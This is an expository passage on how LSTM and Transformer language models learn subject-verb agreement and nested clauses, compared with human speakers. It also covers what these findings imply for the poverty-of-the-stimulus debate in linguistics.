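In the second phase, the models learned something useful while getting worse at one kind of sentence, but the average did not show this. The first two phases resemble predictions from the frequencies of single words and then of word pairs. Some singular verbs, such as "admires", consist of two pieces in the models' vocabulary, so the model needs one more piece of context to include the noun. The phases generally came later for these verbs, which supports the word-frequency interpretation.

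Michaelov and Arnett describe the study as exploratory, and it covers only Transformers, English and attractors in prepositional phrases. They also leave open whether the models were using word-pair frequencies or gradually learning to use a longer context. In either case, the preference for the plural form of one verb and the singular form of another is a reason not to read every number asymmetry as a sign of human-like processing.

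### Why a second distant subject should cause trouble

In all of these comparisons, researchers started from human errors and looked for them in networks. Lakretz's group instead used what they had found inside the LSTM to predict errors that nobody had yet looked for, and then tested people for the same errors.

"The boy that the farmers near the father watch knows" contains a nested dependency, with the pair "farmers … watch" inside the pair "boy … knows". Both pairs have another noun between the subject and the verb. The long-range number units store "singular" at "boy" and close their input gates until "knows". They cannot store the number of "farmers" without losing that of "boy". The short-range units store "plural" at "farmers" but switch to "singular" at "father".

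Working through the combinations shows what each kind of unit would hold just before the inner verb:

| Words before the inner verb | Long-range units | Short-range units | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy that the farmer near the father | Singular | Singular | Singular |
| The boy that the farmer near the fathers | Singular | Plural | Singular |
| The boy that the farmers near the fathers | Singular | Plural | Plural |
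| The boy that the farmers near the father | Singular | Singular | Plural |

In the last row, both kinds of unit hold the wrong number for the inner verb, so the network should do worse than guessing. The same should happen with singular and plural swapped, as in "The boys that the farmer near the fathers". The outer verb should be easier, although its subject is further away, because the long-range units still hold that subject's number.

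The problem should arise only when two long subject–verb pairs are open at once. In "The boy that the farmers watch knows", the short-range units still hold the number of "farmers" at the inner verb. In "The boy says that the farmers near the father watch", the first pair is complete at "says", so the long-range units are free again.

### The Italian LSTM and Italian speakers

Lakretz and colleagues tested these predictions in Italian, partly because the Italian model from Gulordava's group handles nested sentences better than the English one. They built four types of sentence by varying whether the pairs were nested or successive and whether the inner pair was short or long. They scored the LSTM on 4,096 sentences of each type.

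Recordings of the most important number unit matched the account. In successive sentences, its activity returned to near zero after the first verb and then encoded the number of the second subject. In nested sentences, it kept encoding the number of the outer subject until the outer verb, even when the inner subject and verb had the opposite number.

In the human experiment, 61 students at the University of Milano-Bicocca each read 540 sentences, one word every half-second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. A third of the sentences were correct, a third had a verb of the wrong number, and a third were fillers, many with other kinds of mistakes. Failing to notice a verb of the wrong number counted as an agreement error.

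The table gives the results for the second or inner verb when the two subjects differed in number. The examples are translations, with the tested verb in bold.

| Sentence type | Example | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the boys **love** | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| Successive, long | The son says that the friends next to the boy **know** | Almost no errors | Few errors |
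| Nested, short | The son that the boys **observe** avoids | Many errors, but better than chance | More errors than on the outer verb |
| Nested, long | The son that the girls next to the father **love** avoids | Worse than chance | Slightly better than chance |

As predicted, the LSTM usually gave the inner verb of long nested sentences the number of the outer subject. People showed part of this pattern. A difference in number between the two subjects raised their error rate more on the inner verb than on the outer one, even though the outer subject and verb are always farther apart. A theory in which errors simply increase with distance would predict a larger effect on the outer verb.

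But people did not fail on the hardest sentences as the LSTM did. Their performance was just above chance (p = 0.028). They made more errors when the inner pair was long. For the LSTM, the effect of subjects that differed in number was significantly greater with a long inner pair than with a short one, but for people it was not. The tasks also differed, because the LSTM had to predict the verb's form while people judged a verb they had already seen.

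Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, checked the prediction more finely by testing the English LSTM on sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". The model did worse than chance on the inner verb in two combinations of singular and plural nouns, "The key that the men near the cabinet" and "The keys that the man near the cabinets". These are the only two combinations in which both kinds of unit should hold the wrong number.

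The account works less well for the outer verb in English. In nested sentences with a short inner pair, the English LSTM got more than 20 per cent of outer verbs wrong in every combination and did better on the inner verbs. Marvin and Linzen had also found outer verbs harder than inner ones. Storing the outer subject's number is evidently not enough if other signals, such as the number of the noun just read, can outweigh it at the verb.

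### Longer sentences and deeper sentences

Perhaps an LSTM trained on Wikipedia fails on nested sentences only because they are so rare there. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, tested this by training networks on an artificial language full of nested sentences. Its main rule gives two ways of building a sentence S:

S → NP VP, with probability 1 − p₁

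S → NP S VP, with probability p₁

The noun phrase NP and the verb phrase VP always agree in number. The second option puts a whole sentence between them, and that sentence can contain another. With p₁ = 0.5, one sentence in sixteen has at least five subject–verb pairs nested inside one another. A second probability, p₂, controls how many adjective-like words without number separate the nouns and verbs. The researchers could therefore vary the depth of nesting and the number of these words independently.

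They trained six kinds of recurrent network to predict the next word. Three were standard: the simple recurrent network, the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit, which is similar to the LSTM but has fewer gates. The other three were biased towards hierarchical structure. One orders its units so that some change more slowly than others, and the other two can add items to a stack and remove them. All six then had to predict the number of every verb in sentences with up to ten levels of nesting and up to 32 filler words between one noun or verb and the next.

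All six kinds of network handled longer gaps than those in their training data, especially when there was only one subject and verb. One LSTM trained on gaps of at most 16 words succeeded with gaps of 32. None of the networks, including those with a stack, systematically handled sentences nested more deeply than those in training. The LSTM with a stack was almost perfect at nearly all the depths and gaps covered by its training, but this accuracy did not carry over to greater depths.

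At greater depths, the networks with LSTM units or a stack tended to get the innermost verbs right, and sometimes the outermost, but did poorly on those in between. Short-range units would explain the success on the innermost verbs, and long-range units the success on the outermost. Similarly, people tend to accept a sentence with two levels of nesting when its middle verb is missing, but not when another verb is missing.

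### What an LSTM can hold and what it learns

In linguistics, a recursive rule can apply to its own output, like the rule that puts a sentence inside a sentence. A network that had learned such a rule should treat the sixth level of nesting like the fifth, at least until its memory ran out. The artificial-language networks apparently learned to handle particular depths instead, which is evidence against a general recursive rule. But the networks were tiny, with at most 32 units per layer, so memory limits may have contributed.

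These results concern what training produces, not what an LSTM can represent. To check that nested brackets of a single kind all match, a network only has to count how many are open, and one LSTM unit is enough for this, according to work that Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues cite. Nested agreement is harder because it is like having two kinds of bracket, singular and plural. Each verb must match its own subject in number, so the network must remember the order of the open subjects as well as how many there are.

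Even so, a single unit can hold more than one number. In the artificial-language LSTM that the researchers examined most closely, unit 23 carried the number of all three subjects in sentences with three levels, storing each at a different scale. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a plural first subject adds 0.6 to the unit's value and a singular one subtracts 0.6, while the second subject adds or subtracts 0.2 and the third 0.06 in the same way. Plural, singular and plural then give 0.46, and each of the eight possible combinations gives a different value. But with 12 filler words between the nouns and verbs, the unit lost the number of the first subject even in sentences with only two levels.

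An LSTM with few long-range units therefore need not fail on two nested pairs. With 1,300 units, it also has ample room for a second set of number units whose gates open only inside a relative clause. Training on Wikipedia evidently did not produce such a set, presumably because sentences that need it are too rare to affect the training loss much. No network with a fixed number of units and limited precision could handle unlimited nesting, however, because it can store only a limited amount of information.

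Most people find sentences with three levels of nesting nearly impossible to follow, and such sentences are virtually absent from ordinary language. Linguists usually attribute this difficulty to limited memory rather than ignorance of the rule. In the Italian study, Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the difference between the LSTM and people might be one of degree, in that the network can handle one long subject–verb pair at a time and people can handle two. To test this, researchers would have to find out whether people fail on a third pair in the same systematic way that the network fails on a second.

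### Nested sentences in Transformers

Lakretz and colleagues found a similar failure in four sizes of GPT-2, although the circuit explanation does not carry over directly to Transformers, which have no single memory cell to fill. With a short inner pair, as in "The keys that the man holds", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb. With three more words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds", all four fell below chance on that verb but stayed above chance on the outer one. A later version of the paper, *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, extended the comparison to eight Transformers.

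Unlike the LSTM, GPT-2 fell below chance in only one combination, where a singular inner subject stands between two plural nouns. Both plural nouns make a plural verb more likely, and all the English models also made more errors on singular verbs than on plural ones. According to Arehalli and Linzen, Ryu and Lewis suggest that a Transformer's attention can confuse similar words, much as human memory does. This could explain GPT-2's errors, so the LSTM and GPT-2 may fail on the same sentence for different reasons.

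The comparison with people was also uneven. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, points out that the human participants had instructions and substantial training, while the models had neither. The Italian students practised on 40 sentences at the start of each session and learned after every sentence whether they had been right. When Lampinen gave large language models a simple prompt, with much less content than the human training, they processed nested sentences about as reliably as people and handled deeper nesting than the human experiments had included. A reanalysis of the human data also suggested that people may not have performed above chance on the hardest sentences at first.

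This weakens the claim that people can do something with nested clauses that language models cannot. It affects the LSTM result less, because the LSTM's errors on the inner verb were systematic and followed from how its number units work.

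## What agreement results imply about how language can be learned

The agreement studies soon became evidence in a much older argument about how children learn language. Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1960s that children could not work out the structural rules of their language from what they hear unless they were born with a bias towards such rules. An LSTM has no such bias built in, but one that learns a structural rule from plain text is a weaker counterexample than it seems, mainly because Wikipedia contains sentences from which a learner can tell which agreement rule is right.

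### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

The standard example is the English yes/no question. "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?", and a child who hears such sentences could infer either of two rules. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does" or "can") to the front. A structural rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, wherever it stands. The two rules give different questions for a statement like "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The structural rule gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while the linear rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

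The argument from the poverty of the stimulus then runs as follows:

1. Children reliably settle on the structural rule.
2. The sentences they hear fit the linear rule as well.
3. No general-purpose way of learning would favour the structural rule on the basis of those sentences.
4. Children must therefore have an innate bias, specific to language, that leads them to it.

There is good evidence that children learn the structural rule. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, cite experiments in which children applied it consistently from the age of about four and a half. Linguists disagree more about what children hear. An earlier count put the decisive questions at under 0.1 per cent of sentences in speech to children, and Yang and colleagues found 0.22 per cent in their own corpus. Even at 0.1 per cent, a child who hears 6,000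 sentences a day (an invented figure) would hear six decisive examples daily.

Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, set three conditions for an LSTM's success to count as evidence on the claim about general-purpose learning: the network must be a general learner, it must have learned the correct rule, and its training text must be a reasonable stand-in for what a child hears. Researchers worked so hard to rule out shortcuts because of the second condition. A network that makes the verb agree with the first noun, however high its score, is doing what the argument predicts a learner without a structural bias would do.

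Agreement is also an odd test case, because the training text does not fit the simpler rules. About one Wikipedia item in twenty has an attractor, and every such sentence is evidence against agreeing with the nearest noun. Getting these sentences right shows that a network can learn from this evidence, but not that it would prefer the structural rule without it.

### Raw text, generic memory and the size of the corpus

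Gulordava and colleagues and Lakretz and colleagues nevertheless had grounds for their optimism. They showed that a network with a gated memory that can store almost anything can learn a fair amount of agreement just by predicting the next word in raw text. The same kind of memory also tracks quotation marks and the tone of film reviews, so it is not specific to grammar.

Linzen and Baroni argue that every learner needs some bias, because any finite set of sentences fits infinitely many rules. An LSTM's biases come from its gates, its starting weights and its word-by-word processing. If an LSTM masters a construction without being restricted to Merge, the operation in Chomsky's theory that combines two elements into a larger unit, then learning that construction doesn't require an innate restriction to Merge. This wouldn't show that statistics alone were enough, because the LSTM's architecture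 contributed too.

In the Italian experiment, the LSTM did almost as well as native speakers. Linzen and Baroni suspect that the test sentences were too easy to require everything that people know about grammar, since LSTMs had shown clear limits in other tests.

The common objection that networks read far more than any child hears applies much less to the LSTMs than to GPT-2, whose training text Wilcox and colleagues put at about eight human lifetimes of language. At 30,000 words a day, a child hears about 11 million words a year, so the 90 million words used to train Gulordava's English model correspond to roughly eight years. Kuncoro's group got low error rates from 3.2 million words, or less than four months, although tags marked rare nouns as singular or plural.

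The kind of text is a more serious problem. Children hear speech, have to find the words in it, and can connect it with what is happening around them. Linzen and Baroni compare a language model's training to reading whole libraries alone in a dark room. It is unclear whether this makes the network's task harder or easier, since written sentences are also more complex than spoken ones and so contain more evidence about structure.

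Research on learnability soon moved beyond agreement. English allows "What did the nurse administer?", where "what" stands for the missing object, but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", where the object is missing from the phrase "after seeing". Linguists call phrases that block such questions islands, and have long cited islands as evidence for innate knowledge because nobody teaches children the restrictions. According to Wilcox and colleagues, an earlier study by Wilcox, Futrell and Levy found that GPT-2's predictions follow the restrictions for eight of the best-studied kinds of island. But GPT-2 failed on an exception, "I know what you burned after reading yesterday", where "reading" can lack an object because "burned" lacks one too.

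Wilcox and colleagues caution that a model's success has more than one possible explanation. The model may have extended a sentence pattern seen in training to new words, or it may have combined familiar patterns into a new one. Researchers cannot tell these apart without control over the training text. The nonce sentences of 2018 have the same limitation, since their structures could have appeared many times in the LSTM's training text.

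### Question formation as a direct test

To find out which rule a network prefers, researchers have to remove the sentences that decide between the rules. The reasoning is easiest to see in Bayesian terms, with D for the training data:

P(structural | D) / P(linear | D) = [P(D | structural) / P(D | linear)] × [P(structural) / P(linear)]

If both rules fit the data equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and only the learner's prior preference decides between them. Networks do not literally compute this, but the same logic applies. When a network trained on such data meets a new kind of sentence on which the rules disagree, its own biases must determine its choice. For Wikipedia text, the first ratio strongly favours the structural rule, so a correct answer is little evidence of a prior preference for that rule.

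McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, built such a test from a fragment of English with a vocabulary of 66 words. In each network, an encoder read a statement and a decoder either repeated it or turned it into a question, depending on a final marker. The 120,000 training sentences included statements with a relative clause on the subject, such as "the newt who will sleep can confuse my yak", but the networks were trained only to repeat these, never to turn them into questions.

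The researchers tested simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), each with and without attention, which lets the decoder look back at the encoder's states. They trained 100 copies of each on two versions of the language. One used "can", "could", "will" and "would", which have the same form with singular and plural subjects. The other used "do", "does" and their negatives, so agreement gave an extra clue to sentence structure.

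Every design except the simple network without attention got more than 94 per cent of ordinary test sentences exactly right. On the withheld questions, even the best design got only about 13 per cent exactly right, because the networks garbled so many words. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored only the first word, which is enough to show which auxiliary the network had moved.

Only the GRU with attention strongly preferred the main auxiliary. Most LSTMs moved the first auxiliary nearly every time, although one of the 100 LSTMs with attention was almost perfect. The simple networks had no clear preference. All the designs chose the main auxiliary more often when the language had agreement as an extra clue.

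Diagnostic classifiers could identify the main auxiliary from the LSTMs' encodings with high accuracy, so the LSTMs encoded the information they needed but still applied the wrong rule. Even the successful GRUs made some errors unlike children's. Like children, they often produced questions such as "could his newt who can giggle could swim", with the right auxiliary at the front and a copy left in its original position. But just as often they moved the right auxiliary to the front and deleted the wrong one, which children in the comparison study never did.

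McCoy and colleagues concluded in 2018 that a learner may not need a built-in restriction to structural rules, but their follow-up made that conclusion much harder to defend.

### The follow-up with trees and a second task

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, compared two kinds of attention. Location-based attention decides where to look without checking what is there, while content-based attention takes the content into account. The table gives the median share of withheld questions, over 100 copies, that began with the main auxiliary:

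| Network | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | Failed ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

The 2018 GRU used location-based attention, and its success largely disappeared with content-based attention. The simple network did better with content-based attention. Neither mechanism has an obvious connection with phrase structure. Chance also mattered, since individual copies of the simple network with content-based attention scored anywhere from 17 to 90 per cent.

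The difference between the LSTM and the GRU has at least a partial explanation. An LSTM's cell state can grow without limit, so a unit can count words by adding a little at each one, and counting makes it easier to follow linear order. McCoy and colleagues changed the update to a weighted average:

Cₜ = [fₜ / (fₜ + iₜ)] ∘ Cₜ₋₁ + [iₜ / (fₜ + iₜ)] ∘ C̃ₜ

Making the two weights add up to 1 keeps the cell state between −1 and 1. With this change, the LSTM with location-based attention chose the main auxiliary 43 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. Removing the corresponding limit from the GRU lowered its rate from 78 to 54 per cent.

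A preference for the main auxiliary could be specific to questions, so the researchers added a second task based on agreement. The networks had to change past-tense sentences to the present, such as "my yak swam" to "my yak swims". In training, the subject and the noun nearest the verb always required the same verb form. The test used sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swam", where a structural rule gives "swims" and a nearest-noun rule gives "swim".

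Every network that read words in sequence chose the nearest noun almost without exception, including the GRU that had done so well on questions. McCoy and colleagues therefore looked for a design that was structural on both tasks, this time using networks without attention:

| Network | Questions: main auxiliary | Tense: agrees with subject |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2% | 4% |
| LSTM with an ordering of units meant to favour hierarchy | 5% | 5% |
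| GRU | 1% | 4% |
| GRU with brackets added to the text | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-structured GRU, same branching for every sentence | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-structured GRU, correct trees | 99% | 94% |

The only network to pass was the one that combined words according to correct trees in both its encoder and its decoder. Networks given the trees as brackets failed, as did those with a tree structure of the wrong shape. The researchers concluded that a learner may need syntactic structure in its architecture to generalise as humans do, at least when it learns from text alone.

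The sequential networks could learn the structural rules. When McCoy and colleagues added decisive examples, an ordinary GRU learned whichever rule those examples supported, with 100 per cent accuracy on the first word of questions and 91 per cent on main verbs. This fits the Wikipedia results. An LSTM seems to start with a bias towards the nearest noun, and training on the sentences with attractors in ordinary text removes that bias, though not completely. If so, the LSTM's success on agreement shows that text contains rich evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that an LSTM would learn the structural rule from poor evidence, as a child supposedly does.

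The experiment is a limited model of how children learn language. The networks learned one or two tasks in a miniature language, without meaning, intonation or the many other constructions that might reveal that a language has phrases. The researchers supplied the trees, so the successful network's results do not show how a child would find them. McCoy and colleagues suggest that children could get them partly from intonation or meaning, in which case the innate part might be a tendency to look for phrases in those cues.

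### Baroni's case for networks as theories

Baroni (2021), in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, takes the differences between architectures as the main lesson. If networks were blank slates, those that learned from the same data should generalise in the same way. Kharitonov and Chaabouni, whose experiment Baroni describes, trained four kinds of network on just four examples:

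- aabaa → b
- bbabb → a
- aaaaa → a
- bbbbb → b

The output could be the middle letter or the third letter. Given "aaabaaa", Transformers and LSTMs with attention strongly preferred the middle letter, b. LSTMs without attention and convolutional networks, which process a sequence through overlapping windows, strongly preferred the third letter, a. Baroni calls the middle-letter rule hierarchical. That label may be too strong, since LSTMs with attention followed the linear rule on both of McCoy's tasks.

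Baroni proposes treating a trained network as a linguistic theory. Like a grammar, it predicts which sentences speakers will accept, and its architecture represents assumptions about how people learn and process language. On this view, an experiment on an LSTM tests those particular assumptions and cannot settle whether human knowledge of language is innate or learned.

Baroni admits that most researchers have not done what the proposal requires. They moved from LSTMs to Transformers because Transformers did better in applications, and they hardly discussed which was the better model of people. They mostly checked whether networks reproduce known facts. A theory is also hard to trust if its predictions change with the random starting weights. Baroni's best example of how to proceed is the nested-clause study by Lakretz and colleagues, which tested a new prediction on people.

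Few theoretical linguists paid attention to the agreement results. Baroni counted only six works in theoretical linguistics among the 514 that Google Scholar listed in May 2021 as citing the 2016 agreement paper, and three of the six were opinion pieces.

### Tests with child-sized text

Later experiments weakened the claim that a network needs trees to learn a structural rule. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) cites work by Ahuja and colleagues, who used the same question data but trained their networks as language models. These networks learned the structural rule. Predicting every word may force a network to learn more about a sentence than converting it into another sentence does. Hobbs and McCoy's small Transformers also learned the correct agreement rule from ambiguous sentences, as long as the sentences had the right mix of subjects and verbs.

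These results come from artificial languages, but *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) used speech to children. Yang and colleagues list it among the studies in which networks without a structural bias failed to learn the question rule.

In a broader test, Yang and colleagues trained LSTMs, Transformers and 5-gram models on mixtures of speech transcripts and simple written text, in amounts meant to match children's exposure to language. Estimates of how many words children hear by age five range from 6 to 60 million. At every amount except the largest, they removed the sentences that directly support the correct rules. A model passed an item if it preferred, for example, "Can the man the boy did see explain?" to "Did the man the boy see can explain?"

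| Training text | LSTM | Transformer | 5-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 53.4% | 55.7% | 60.7% |
| 30 million | 50.6% | 54.7% | 56.8% |
| 50 million | 45.8% | 53.8% | 56.9% |
| 100 million, nothing removed | 45.1% | 51.9% | 57.5% |

Yang and colleagues stress that Transformers scored above chance with only 10 million words, and take this as a sign that the models extract structure from indirect evidence. This is hard to accept for questions, because the 5-gram model did better at every size even though it cannot represent the rule, presumably by benefiting from odd local sequences such as "see can explain". Also, neither network improved with more text, while children of four or five have mastered the rule.

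The case is stronger for islands, where the LSTM's score rose from 74.7 to 82.8 per cent and the 5-gram model's from 58.3 to 63.9. Restoring the direct evidence made no consistent difference. Yang and colleagues also gave small Transformers three extra biases, including one towards syntactic trees. These improved the models' grammar in general but did not reliably help with the constructions central to the argument. Innate syntax may therefore not be necessary for learning such rules, but nobody has yet built a network that learns them as efficiently as a child does.

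### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

By this time, many theoretical linguists had joined the debate. Futrell and Mahowald had argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that linguists should take language models seriously, and their 2026 paper answers the commentaries on that article. They quote Bolhuis and colleagues, who call language models "useless for linguistics" because these are probabilistic systems that need vast amounts of data to analyse strings of words. Bolhuis and colleagues hold that human language rests on a mental system that builds hierarchical structures recursively.

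Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system can learn from strings and still represent more than strings. Children learn from sound, and nobody infers that they know only patterns of sound. The LSTM supports them on this narrow point, because the activity of unit 1150 tracks the main clause across intervening nouns and verbs even though the network was trained only on sequences of words. They argue that the necessary innate biases may be softer than linguists assumed and useful for more than language, but they do not claim that networks disprove such biases.

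Lupyan (2025) takes the same side in a commentary, *Large language models have learned to use language*. Lupyan objects to judging models by how well they conform to generative grammar, the tradition that Chomsky founded, and calls this standard "self-serving and unscientific".

Another objection concerns languages that no human community could have. Mitchell and Bowers found that their LSTM handled partly reversed English about as well as normal English, and they argue that such a learner explains little about people. Futrell and Mahowald answer with a 2024 study they co-authored, in which every impossible variant was harder for language models to learn than English. They add that people can learn some impossible rules too.

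The objection is a good one against using an LSTM to explain why human languages are alike, but it does not support the claim that general-purpose learning must fail. The ideal test of that claim is a learner that is not specially suited to human language. The less its design favours English over reversed English, the stronger the evidence its success provides against the claim.

*Not-So-Strange Love* (2026) argues that language models and generative theories are more compatible than they appear. Futrell and Mahowald accept that networks may succeed because they have learned the formal structures that generative linguists describe, which they would count as a striking victory for generative linguistics. But they think the success of language models so far favours the rival tradition, which derives grammar from patterns of use. The LSTM's agreement circuit does not fit either view neatly.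 It follows clause structure better than a list of word patterns would, but it has no reliable place to store the number of a second distant subject, which a recursive grammar would require.
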